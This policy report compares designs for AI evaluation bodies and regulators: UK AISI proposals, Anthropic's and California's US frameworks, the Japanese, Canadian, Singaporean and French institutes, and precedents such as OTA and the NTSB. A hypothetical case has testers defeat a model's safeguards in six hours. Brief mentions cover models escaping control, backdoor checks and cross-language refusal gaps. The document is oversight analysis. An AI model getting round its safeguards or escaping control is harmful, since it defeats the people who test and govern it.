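Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single oversight body with real powers, covering the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, September 2026). Before deciding, its members questioned Kanishka Narayan, the government's AI minister, in February (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

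A regulator responsible for human rights would need evidence on discrimination, which ministers removed from AISI's remit in 2025. If AISI advised that regulator, there would be strong pressure to restore discrimination to its remit. The Commons committee's narrower focus on high-risk systems fits AISI's current work better, but leaves discrimination to other bodies.

### Private auditors under licence

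Jay Obernolte's draft Great American AI Act would have the American center license private auditors to examine AI developers. It also includes the $100 million a year that he thinks the center needs. Private auditors can match AI companies' salaries more easily than a government agency can, and the center could concentrate on judging whether the auditors' methods were sound.

Licensing auditors does not settle how much risk is acceptable or who can stop a model. California and Anthropic have proposed quite different answers.

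California's SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and use, and have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

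Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the government much less discretion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it could foreseeably cause, in the near future, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

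Fixing the threshold in law protects companies from arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, because the American government restricted the company's newest models earlier in 2026 and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including California's.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets acceptable risk | Who enforces | What happens to the existing institute | Money proposed |
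|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Developers make the safety case and AISI checks it | AI Security Board | AISI, with the board able to order shutdowns | AISI becomes the regulator | No figure |
| Tony Blair Institute | Developers and private assessors, with AISI testing for research | Departments, regulators and expert bodies | Existing regulators, with ministers as a stopgap | AISI becomes a statutory arm's-length body | More for regulators, possible industry contributions |
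| Commons committee | Independent evaluators and AISI | Ministers | New regulator | AISI remains the technical adviser | No figure in the report's summary |
| Licensed auditors | Private auditors | The statute (Anthropic) or the state (California) | A federal judge (Anthropic) or the state (California) | The American center licenses auditors | $100 million a year (Great American AI Act) |

### The argument for keeping evaluation and enforcement apart

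Supporters of keeping evaluation separate from regulation argue that companies are less open with an enforcer, that an enforcer has a stake in its own past findings, and that legal work displaces research. Supporters of giving evaluators regulatory powers reply that a company can withdraw voluntary access, and that a government or company can ignore findings that have no legal force.

The Tony Blair Institute mainly argued that companies would trust AISI less, and so be less open with it, if it became a regulator. For example, an engineer who notices a model behaving oddly during a test, and cannot explain why, might mention it to an AISI researcher who wants to understand it. If that researcher could suspend the company's licence, a lawyer would probably want to approve the conversation first.

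This argument is plausible, but AISI has no regulatory powers and still did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept inside the United States. Companies may also be less open now than the argument assumes. SCL reports that former employees told the Commons committee about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. The Tony Blair Institute's paper was also shaped in part by people with an interest in the outcome, including an Anthropic co-founder and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

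The premise is therefore stronger for informal conversations than for access to models, because a law can make a company hand over a model more easily than it can make an engineer volunteer a suspicion. A separate regulator would not fully solve the problem, because companies would become just as guarded with AISI if it passed everything it heard to the regulator. Parliament could let AISI share its test results but bar the regulator from using voluntary remarks to justify a fine. Some countries protect evidence given to accident investigators in a similar way.

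The premise about past findings is that a regulator may be reluctant to reveal its own mistakes. If it licenses a model in March and a test in July shows that the model was dangerous all along, publishing the result means admitting that the licence was wrong. A separate evaluator would find this easier, but it would have a similar problem if it had given the model a good report itself. AISI will also have a stake in its own standards once it publishes them.

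Under the present system, developers have a larger conflict of interest than a regulator that wants to avoid embarrassment would have. Each developer applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its own model meets it, with a product launch at stake. The regulator's conflict is a good reason to have separate people check its decisions, but not to leave the final decision with the company. Licensing auditors would not remove the regulator's conflict either, because if an auditor missed a serious danger, the American center would have to admit that it had licensed the wrong firm.

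ControlAI's proposed licences would create a lot of legal work. Companies would appeal against refusals, data centres would dispute their obligations, and courts would want to know exactly how AISI had tested a model. AISI could hire lawyers for much of this, but only the people who ran a test can defend its details. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, so a few large cases could displace a noticeable share of its research.

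Supporters of these proposals reply that research has limited value if nobody has to respond to it. The American center's tests, for example, apparently had little influence on the export restrictions on Anthropic's models. This argument supports requiring someone to respond, but that could be a separate regulator rather than the tester. A separate regulator would, however, need enough experts to understand AISI's evidence, and would recruit them from the same small group of people as AISI.

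These points weigh against involving AISI in decisions to fine companies or halt releases, but much less against giving it a legal right to test models. Parliament could let AISI decide which models it needs to examine and leave the new regulator to punish any company that refuses. AISI would then no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill, and it would not have to run the legal case itself.

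### The promise of a statutory footing

In its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. Press reports from the summer of 2024, cited by the Tony Blair Institute, had already described a bill that would make AISI an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

ControlAI treats the January promise as support for its own plan, but a statutory body is not necessarily a regulator. Parliament could protect AISI's remit from changes like the one Peter Kyle made a month after the promise without giving AISI any power over companies.

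In July 2025 Ritchie and colleagues noted that the new government had still not regulated the development of the most advanced AI. On 8 January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that ministers had "stalled" on rules due in that session of Parliament, leaving companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Ministers' later answers shifted from promising a law to promising to act on evidence.

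- On 23 February 2026, Narayan told Parliament that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, and that the government would "act where evidence shows further measures are needed", according to Hansard.
- On 28 April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions (Hansard has the full exchange).
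- On 16 July, a minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to AISI and to a "regulation for growth Bill", as Hansard shows.
- On 11 September, the Cabinet Office rejected a proposal for an emergency power to shut down an AI model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that officials were still considering "targeted interventions" for the most serious risks.

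Waiting for evidence is sensible policy if ministers explain in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, they can acknowledge each worrying AISI result and still conclude that it does not yet justify a law. The Commons committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, which suggests that the government had not done this.

Burnham's November proposals also left unfulfilled the ministers' promise to give AISI legal protection. The independent evaluations that 10 Downing Street offered would still depend on the companies' consent. By then AISI had moved to a new host department, still without that protection. The Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, which would be an obvious place to provide it.

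### A serious finding one week before release

Suppose an American company plans to release a model in Britain and the United States. A week before the release, testers find that the model can take over a well-defended company network without human help, a capability that AISI could not establish for Mythos Preview. The developer replies that its safeguards will block such requests, but the testers get past the safeguards in six hours.

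At present AISI would tell the company and warn ministers, who could alert hospitals and banks. The company would still decide whether to release the model.

Under ControlAI's design, the company would have needed a licence before it began training the model, so AISI would already know about the model and hold a plan for shutting it down. AISI could block the release until the company made a convincing safety case, or the AI Security Board could order a shutdown. This would be fast, but AISI would be testing the model, making the case against it and ruling on that case in the same week. It might also have to explain why it had approved the company's plans.

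ControlAI's draft bill could turn a test result into evidence for a criminal prosecution. The bill lists breaking into computer systems independently as one of the skills that suggest a model is approaching superintelligence. A marked improvement in any of these skills would create a presumption that the company's work had carried a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company had unreasonably disregarded this risk. A conviction could bring a life sentence, which would give engineers a strong reason not to discuss the result with testers.

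The Tony Blair Institute's design would let AISI publish a warning and pass its findings to other regulators, such as the financial regulator, which could tell banks to prepare. But a minister's stopgap power would apply to companies that broke a binding rule, and a developer that had run every required test and reported the results might not have broken any. Unless Parliament had also provided a power to delay dangerous models, the developer could release its model despite AISI's warning.

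Under the Commons committee's plan, if ministers had already banned the sale of any model with this ability whose safeguards resisted expert attack for less than, say, 100 hours, the regulator could compare AISI's six hours with that minimum and delay the release the same day. If ministers had set no minimum, they would have to choose one within a week while the company lobbied them. The developer could challenge the decision, but the model would stay off the British market during the challenge if the law let the regulator's order take effect immediately.

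With licensed auditors, a private firm would make the finding. Under Anthropic's version, the firm would have until Thursday to report an imminent risk, leaving the Commerce Department four days to persuade a judge. The department would need evidence that someone was likely to use the model soon to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Showing that the model could take over a network would not be enough. Six hours of successful attacks on safeguards would help, but might not be enough either. Under California's recommendations, the state could order a shutdown without waiting for a court, but it would have to decide whether an unreleased model counted as an emergency.

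One large advantage of the American designs over the British ones is that they apply where the company builds the model. A British regulator could block the launch in Britain, but the company could still release the model in the United States, where criminals could use it against British networks. When the Cabinet Office rejected the emergency power in September, it argued that blocking access in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing a model. A British delay would still be useful if it gave the company a reason to fix the safeguards before launching anywhere. This is more likely when Britain is a valuable market and other governments are ready to impose the same delay.

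## Japan, Canada, Singapore and France: institutes hosted by other organisations

Japan, Canada, Singapore and France each placed their evaluation body inside existing organisations. Japan chose a government-affiliated technology agency. Canada divided the work between a ministry, a public research council and a research institute. Singapore used a university centre, and France used a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory. All four countries avoided the delay of building an agency like Britain's, but each body works within the limits of its host.

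The main source for Singapore and France is the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which describes the network as it stood in autumn 2024. The table's entries for these two countries are therefore less current than those for Japan and Canada.

| Country | Host | Latest funding figure | Staff | Written remit | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
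| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | ¥8.8 billion, one-off, for the institute and related work (2025 financial year) | About 30 (March 2026) | Study evaluation methods and standards, and cooperate with foreign institutes | Open-source testing tool (September 2025) |
| Canada | Innovation ministry, with two research partners | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | No official figure confirmed | Advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand risks and act on them | Guidance on what evaluators should report (July 2026) |
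| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) | No official figure confirmed | Testing, safe model design, and checks on the origin of AI content | Report on joint tests in several languages (June 2025) |
| France | Inria and the Laboratory for Metrology and Testing (LNE) | No official figure confirmed | No official figure confirmed | Research, new evaluations and recurring test campaigns | Statement on evaluation, with the other members of the international network (February 2026) |

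### Japan's hub and its partners

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Its host, IPA, answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. According to J-AISI (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part in its work. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director reviews projects.

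J-AISI's original remit was to study safety evaluations and standards, determine how to conduct evaluations, and cooperate with institutes abroad. It did not clearly include testing advanced models. The institute's open-source tool fits this remit well. It turns J-AISI's written guides into test questions and data that a company can use on its own AI system. Some checks run automatically, while others require a person to answer questions, such as whether the company tracks where its data came from. The tool could help a firm that sells a chatbot to hospitals, but it does not give the government information about what the newest models can do.

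In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office described J-AISI's weaknesses in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute. J-AISI could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and it had not checked models for backdoors (hidden means of access) or for deliberate attempts to influence users' opinions. It had given other countries, under its own name, a dataset that the National Institute of Informatics had built for making Japanese-language models safer. It had also published under its own name a tool built by NEC and other contractors that automatically checks for harmful output.

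The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money. It had a reason to stress those shortages, because it was arguing for a larger institute. But it also leads the council that sets J-AISI's policy, and its account is more credible because it was criticising an arrangement for which it was partly responsible.

More money would not remove every obstacle for J-AISI. In *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (J-AISI, 2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose participants have different computer systems and rules for handling information. It says that these differences and its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. For example, if a developer gave J-AISI confidential details of an unreleased model and the best person to test it worked at a partner laboratory, J-AISI might have to settle which organisation's rules applied before the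 test could begin. Hiring more people at IPA would help with this only if it made J-AISI less reliant on its partners.

J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic, a leading developer, in October 2025 on sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and discussing where the technology is heading. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main areas of cooperation does not mention access to unreleased models.

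J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance company, which raises a question about the institute's independence. She knows the problems that large companies face when they adopt AI, which is useful for writing guides. But the Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral third party, and Sompo could buy the products that J-AISI assesses. Nobody has shown that this affected J-AISI's work, and the institute discloses her second job. The conflict would matter more if J-AISI helped to certify products, as the government now plans.

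### New money and new tasks in Japan

The Japan News' *AI Safety Agency to Triple Staff to Bolster Defenses Against 'Backdoors'* (2025) reported in November that the government wanted to expand J-AISI from about 30 people to around 100. On 19 December the Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200, the size of Britain's institute. The Cabinet Office's less ambitious roadmap would bring J-AISI to 60 people in the 2026 financial year, which ends in March 2027, and to 100 by the 2028 financial year. The target of 60 is the best guide to J-AISI's size in the near term, because it was already recruiting towards that number in the spring.

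The government put ¥8.8 billion into the expansion through a supplementary budget, compared with ¥380 million a year earlier. That is about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used to compare Japan with Britain. J-AISI cannot spend all of this on its own testing. Some goes to another public laboratory for research on robots that work alongside people, and some goes through METI to IPA, which uses it to hire private companies.

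The supplementary budget is also a poor source of money for permanent jobs, because the schedule in METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) runs only until March 2027. A government summary of AI requests for the regular 2026 budget included a new item, apparently worth ¥680 million, for J-AISI and its partners to help make AI agents secure. Even if granted in full, that would have covered less than a tenth of the supplementary sum. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party recommended regular grants and salaries above civil-service levels. Both proposals address a real problem, as J-AISI also says that civil-service pay rules make recruitment harder.

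The new money came with many new tasks. The Cabinet Office's plan asks J-AISI to do the following, among other things:

- test whether people could misuse advanced models, including to make chemical or biological weapons
- assess deepfakes and copyright infringement
- develop tests for healthcare, robotics, finance and education
- contribute to a system for certifying AI products
- collect reports of AI incidents and share them with security agencies
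- support official investigations under Article 16 of Japan's AI Act, including into discrimination in hiring.

This is a large expansion of remit for a body that had not yet tested an advanced model by itself. Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen requires biologists and secure facilities, and assessing copyright requires lawyers and a way to compare works. Participants in the Cabinet Office's consultations advised it to set priorities that fit J-AISI's resources and timetable. The roadmap puts building a test environment before running tests, but it starts work on certification, standards and information sharing at about the same time.

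The plan for borrowed staff suggests that testing may not be J-AISI's top priority. In April the Cabinet Office was seeking 13 officials from other ministries for one or two years. Five would work on industry guidelines, data quality and certification. Only three would work on AI security and national security, and another three would run the organisation. These posts are only part of the staff, because J-AISI was separately hiring researchers and engineers. Ministries can also lend administrators more easily than specialists in attacking AI models.

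Britain, by contrast, gave its new task of tracking biological threats to a separate laboratory. Japan did keep one task separate. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) asks J-AISI to evaluate how capable models are at cyberattacks, but puts the Cabinet Secretariat in charge of coordinating searches for weaknesses in important government systems. J-AISI therefore does not have to repair those systems in an emergency.

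Some of the new work pushes J-AISI towards promoting AI. The Cabinet Office said the institute's purpose was to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Two of the three missions it proposed were to spread good AI products and to make Japanese industry more competitive, and the third was to prevent threats to national security. METI went further and said its part of the programme was intended to increase private investment in AI. By that measure, a test that persuaded a company to delay a dangerous product would count against the programme. METI also set narrower targets, such as one guide, one tool and three datasets, which are much better measures of an evaluation body's work.

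In her May slides, *JAI-Trust*, Murakami (2026) described the missions more cautiously, saying that J-AISI was considering how to contribute to them through research, information and technical work. This wording leaves the promotion to others, and the government would do well to adopt it in any future law.

Other tasks bring J-AISI closer to regulation. It is to give technical help with voluntary guidelines and, where necessary, binding rules, and to supply information that others could use to keep high-risk products off the market. It would not issue orders itself, but, as with the EU AI Office, companies may become more guarded with it if it also supports official investigations.

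The July plan's one clear improvement was a promised mechanism for connecting J-AISI's results to ministries' rules, guidelines and operations, so that somebody would have to consider them. Four days earlier, the Prime Minister's office had reported Takaichi's promise to review the AI Act so that the government could evaluate highly capable AI. Neither document specifies whether a developer would have to hand over a model, which is the most important question for J-AISI's future access.

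### Canada's division between ministry and researchers

Canada's institute is abbreviated CAISI, as the American center was before its latest renaming. The Government of Canada gave it an initial C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year (*Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Its office in the innovation ministry (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) handles policy and relations with other countries.

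Researchers outside the office do most of the scientific work, in two streams. In one, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds projects that researchers propose. CIFAR received a C$27 million federal contribution for this. If that comes out of the same budget as the C$50 million, it is just over half of the total. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. In the other stream, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister, reports 13 of these, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new evaluations.

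The CIFAR stream gives researchers some protection from changes in political priorities. One of its projects deals with AI models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than speakers of others. British ministers removed bias from AISI's focus in 2025, and a Canadian minister who wanted to do the same would have to change an agreement with CIFAR or wait for existing grants to end. The researchers can also build expertise over several years, which suits hard questions about how models work.

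But grants are a slow way to respond if a company announces a model with alarming cyber capabilities, because the government has to invite proposals and wait for a committee to choose one. The National Research Council could act faster if it had the right specialists and access to the model. When the institute launched, The Logic reported that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to test before release. The institute's official page (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) now mentions joint testing with other countries, but not pre-deployment access.

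The division also makes it harder to know who is responsible for a result. A team funded by CIFAR might find that a method for detecting deepfakes works well, while the National Research Council finds that it fails on phone recordings, and both could be right about their own tests. The ministry's office would then have to explain the difference to a court or police force that wanted to use the method, although neither team works for the office.

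The innovation ministry's page presents safety as a way to prepare for the adoption of AI, and the institute has signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on safety research and testing. A ministry that wants the country's AI companies to succeed may be uncomfortable publishing a bad result about one of them. That is a good reason to agree with Cohere in advance on what the institute will publish, though it is not evidence that anyone has softened a result.

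The institute's first blog post, in July 2026, gives evaluators useful advice on what information to share so that people can understand and trust their results. This is a sensible subject for a small body, because good reporting rules can improve tests run by much larger ones. It is also the kind of work that Canada's arrangement favours, since the institute could write such advice without secret access to any model.

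Canada's institute has faced less visible pressure to grow than Japan's. It has added partnerships, including a C$1 million joint programme with AISI on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, but these fall within its original research remit. In its briefing note, the ministry still listed the institute's funding as the original C$50 million.

### Singapore's university centre and France's laboratories

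Singapore set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. The S$50 million grant therefore predates the centre's current role, and the Centre for Future Generations could not tell how much of it was left. Dividing the grant by the years since 2022 would give little indication of what Singapore now spends on testing AI.

A university is a good host for a body that intends to publish. Academics build their careers on papers that others can check, and a minister who tried to block a paper would probably face more resistance there than at a government agency such as NIST.

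The same openness makes secret work harder. A university has students, visitors, shared computer systems and many researchers without security clearance. A developer might reasonably refuse to store an unreleased model there, and an intelligence agency might refuse to say which cyberattack it fears most. A university can build a secure laboratory for such tests, but researchers there would have to accept limits on what they publish and so lose part of the advantage of being at a university.

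These are likely effects, not observed ones, in Singapore's case. By autumn 2024 the country had tested a leading model by simulated attack, so its arrangement had not prevented such work. Singapore also runs an annual-style challenge in which teams try to break AI safeguards. J-AISI brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 session.

Being hosted by a university does not remove the pressure to promote AI either. The Centre for Future Generations lists the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority as one of the university centre's parent organisations, and notes that the university centre must balance safety against innovation and adoption. If the authority decides whether to renew the funding, it can influence which projects begin even if it never changes a finished paper.

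France started with laboratories that already had the relevant skills. Inria is the national research institute for computer science. LNE specialises in metrology, the science of measurement, and its work includes checking that a test gives the same answer when repeated. In July 2024 the two set up an AI evaluation centre to develop new tests, provide the equipment for them and hold regular evaluation campaigns. In February 2025 France created a national institute, INESIA, which Murakami treats as the French equivalent of the other safety institutes.

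Combining Inria and LNE makes technical sense because Inria's researchers can design tests for new AI capabilities, and LNE can check whether the scores change when a different team runs them. A single new agency would have to recruit both kinds of specialist, perhaps from these same laboratories.

A shared structure needs a rule for who decides how to act on a finding. If Inria's researchers found a way to make a widely used model help with an attack, LNE might want to repeat the test before warning anyone, while Inria might prefer to warn the developer that evening. Both positions are reasonable. France could keep its laboratories and still name one official who must sign each finding and send it to the developer and the responsible minister.

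Shared structures also make costs harder to track. The Centre for Future Generations described French funding as unclear. When two established laboratories pay for staff and computers out of their general budgets, parliament cannot easily tell whether funding for evaluation has grown or been diverted to other work.

### How the network divides the work

The four institutes belong to an international network with Australia, the European Union, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and had held five meetings by February 2026. Britain has coordinated it since November 2025.

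The network lets a small institute concentrate on what it does well and take other methods from its partners. Canada and Australia lead the work on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, and published a research agenda in July 2025. Singapore and Britain lead tests of models in different languages, according to the Canadian briefing note. Japan's Cabinet Office credits J-AISI with leading the network's joint testing. Both accounts could be right if J-AISI coordinates the programme and other institutes design particular tests.

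The multilingual exercise is an example of work that no small institute could easily do alone. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in another language. Testing for this requires people who can translate the request naturally and judge whether the answer is harmful or merely clumsy. Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, while other members could cover their own languages. The members published a first account for the Paris summit in February 2025, and a detailed report followed in June.

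The exercise was designed to improve the tests as well as to learn about the models. Its detailed report is titled *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and J-AISI describes the joint exercises mainly as a way for members to share methods. This aim is modest but necessary, because if two countries translate a request differently, a gap between their scores may come from the translation rather than the model. The members released reports on another joint exercise in July 2025.

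In February 2026 the network published a document on what its members agreed about evaluation and what remained open. They agreed, among other things, that every evaluation should have a clear purpose. This has practical consequences for the institutes in this section. A test meant to help a hospital choose a chatbot needs different questions from one meant to warn a security agency, and J-AISI now has to serve both.

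The network also changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Murakami dates the change to February 2026, but according to J-AISI's annual report, members agreed on it in San Diego in December 2025. December is more likely, since the report also lists a British government announcement from that month that already used the new name.

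By then Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so the old name no longer described the network's two best-known members. It had never suited the EU AI Office, which is a regulator. The new name describes a task all ten members can share: agreeing on how to measure AI systems. Each government can then decide how much risk to accept. The name fits an evidence function well, but it also implies a smaller commitment, because members can agree on a measurement without telling the public that a model is unsafe.

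Small institutes can share methods, but each still needs the developer's consent to access unreleased models. J-AISI could learn a good deal from the results of Britain's AISI without repeating its tests. But when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, an institute that relied on AISI for such findings would have had none for that model.

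## Three older evidence bodies: technology assessment, accident investigation and budget forecasting

The first AI evaluation bodies had existed for three years by November 2026, so their records are too short to show which designs last. Three older bodies have longer records. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for Congress from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American transport accidents since 1967. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances under a 2011 law.

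The three differ in how close they come to giving advice. OTA compared policy options without choosing between them. The NTSB recommends specific changes and campaigns for them. The OBR is not allowed to consider alternatives to government policy.

### Technology assessment under a two-party board

Members of Congress wanted OTA because they depended on the executive branch for technical advice. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) recounts that industry suspected regulation in disguise and that critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Emilio Daddario, the congressman who first proposed the office, replied that it would only supply information, and a Republican supporter promised that it would not make recommendations. OTA's role was therefore limited to supplying evidence partly as a concession to its opponents.

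Congress kept close control of the new Office of Technology Assessment. According to one Texas Democrat, the original bill would have given the President control of seven of the eleven seats on its board. The final law gave all the votes to six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains the other rules. The two chambers took turns providing the chair. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. Committee chairs could request studies, including on behalf of their senior minority member, and so could the board. The director could start one only after consulting the board.

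A typical OTA report set out several policies with the arguments for and against each, and left Congress to choose. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that many members "do not want to be told what to do". They wanted an assessment they could trust whatever they decided.

OTA received $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, gives $21.97 million and 190 employees, but the budget figure predates a small cut during the year. The law allowed only 143 staff, so the 190 probably included contractors. OTA ran no tests, yet even without adjusting for inflation, its budget was about twice what the American AI center received from Congress in 2026.

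Congress tolerated little independence from OTA. In the late 1970s, the office's second director, Russell Petersen, drew up his own list of priority subjects. He lasted barely a year, and Kunkle writes that the office was nearly eliminated. His successor, John Gibbons, restored its standing by surveying committees every year about what they needed.

The other dispute was over a 1984 OTA study that cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, and experts from the missile programme challenged the study's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons supported the study, although Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Whether or not the study was right, its technical judgement made OTA look partisan to the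 plan's supporters.

### Why Congress stopped OTA's funding

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. OTA's funding was about 1 per cent of the bill that paid for the legislative branch. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that total spending in the House version was $26 million below its limit, enough to keep OTA open. The closure was therefore at least partly a symbol of thrift.

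The main votes were close.

| Vote in 1995 | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| House, on replacing a plan to fund OTA with a $15 million version inside the Congressional Research Service | 228–201 | The cheaper version went forward |
| House, on adding that version to the bill | 213–214 | Defeated, but leaders cancelled the result after a dispute over two members' votes |
| House, on the same question the next day | 220–204 | Approved |
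| Senate, on a similar $15 million rescue | 45–54 | Defeated |

Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close OTA. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that they agreed with Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury". It closed on 29 September. The Congressional Research Service's history states that the House rescue failed, but AIP's account from the time and the Senate committee report quoted in the history both show that it passed.

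Critics said OTA was too slow, a fair complaint about its main reports, which could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said too many arrived after Congress had already decided. OTA partly made up for this with briefings and testimony. Its work could also stay useful for years. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) notes that the office reissued a 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. An AI evaluator could not rely on its findings lasting that long, because a report that took 18 months would probably describe a model that few people still used.

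The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work is much weaker. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its funding, said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, could do the same job. The Senate appropriations committee objected that the research service worked in a very different way and that a merger would harm it. GAO's later output is also evidence against Packard's claim. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had produced 16 by 2019, while OTA published nearly 750 documents in its lifetime. OTA's total includes background papers and workshop proceedings, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. In 2019 GAO also planned to expand its science team from 49 analysts to 140, almost exactly OTA's old staff limit. Congress is unlikely to have needed such a team if other agencies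 had already been doing the work.

All of OTA's board members, including the Republicans, spoke up for it, and the rescue would have passed the Senate if five senators had switched sides. But Packard and Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittees that wrote the spending bills, both wanted it closed. OTA also had few defenders outside Congress. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) warned in July that the office could disappear unless it won significant public support. Kunkle had seen an underlying problem in OTA's avoidance of controversy, which had earned it a reputation for balance but had also made it resemble the Congressional Research Service, so a separate office was harder to justify.

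Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, which still provides for its board, powers and duties. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out. The same thing could happen to the American AI center even if the bills to put it into law pass, because Congress can authorize a body indefinitely and still close it by appropriating nothing.

### What could transfer from OTA

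A board split equally between the parties, like OTA's, could suit an AI evaluator. A majority vote to change OTA's policies needed support from at least one member of each party, whereas Howard Lutnick changed the American center's tasks with a press release. OTA's ban on its director holding another job would also be easy to copy. The director of Japan's institute, by contrast, also works for an insurance company.

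Unlike OTA, which belonged to Congress, the American center belongs to the executive branch, so a board of legislators with power to hire and dismiss its director would probably be unconstitutional. Congress could give the board a narrower role, such as receiving every test result and requesting studies, or it could set up its own evaluator.

OTA's methods would transfer less well. Its founding law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it mostly gathered and assessed what others knew. An AI evaluation body under the same rule would have to rely on companies' own tests, which would defeat much of its purpose.

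### Accident investigation outside the transport department

Congress placed the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967. It made the board a separate agency through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, because investigators have to be free to criticise the department that regulates transport.

In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, the NTSB blamed systemic problems, including air traffic control procedures and poor safety oversight by the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA, which runs air traffic control, is part of the Department of Transportation. If the NTSB had still been part of the department, its investigators would have been reporting on their own colleagues.

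The NTSB investigates accidents, identifies the probable cause and recommends changes to whoever can make them, but it cannot rewrite a safety rule or ground an airline. It can make recommendations before its final report. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* records 131 new recommendations that year, 14 of them urgent.

Under section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code, published by GovInfo, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to a recommendation in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet completed, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal law. The section does not bind the airlines, manufacturers and state governments that also receive recommendations.

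This forces the department to make a decision without giving investigators control over it. If the department thinks a new cockpit device costs too much for the lives it would save, it can refuse, but it must give its reasons in writing, where the NTSB and Congress can challenge them.

### What the acceptance rate means

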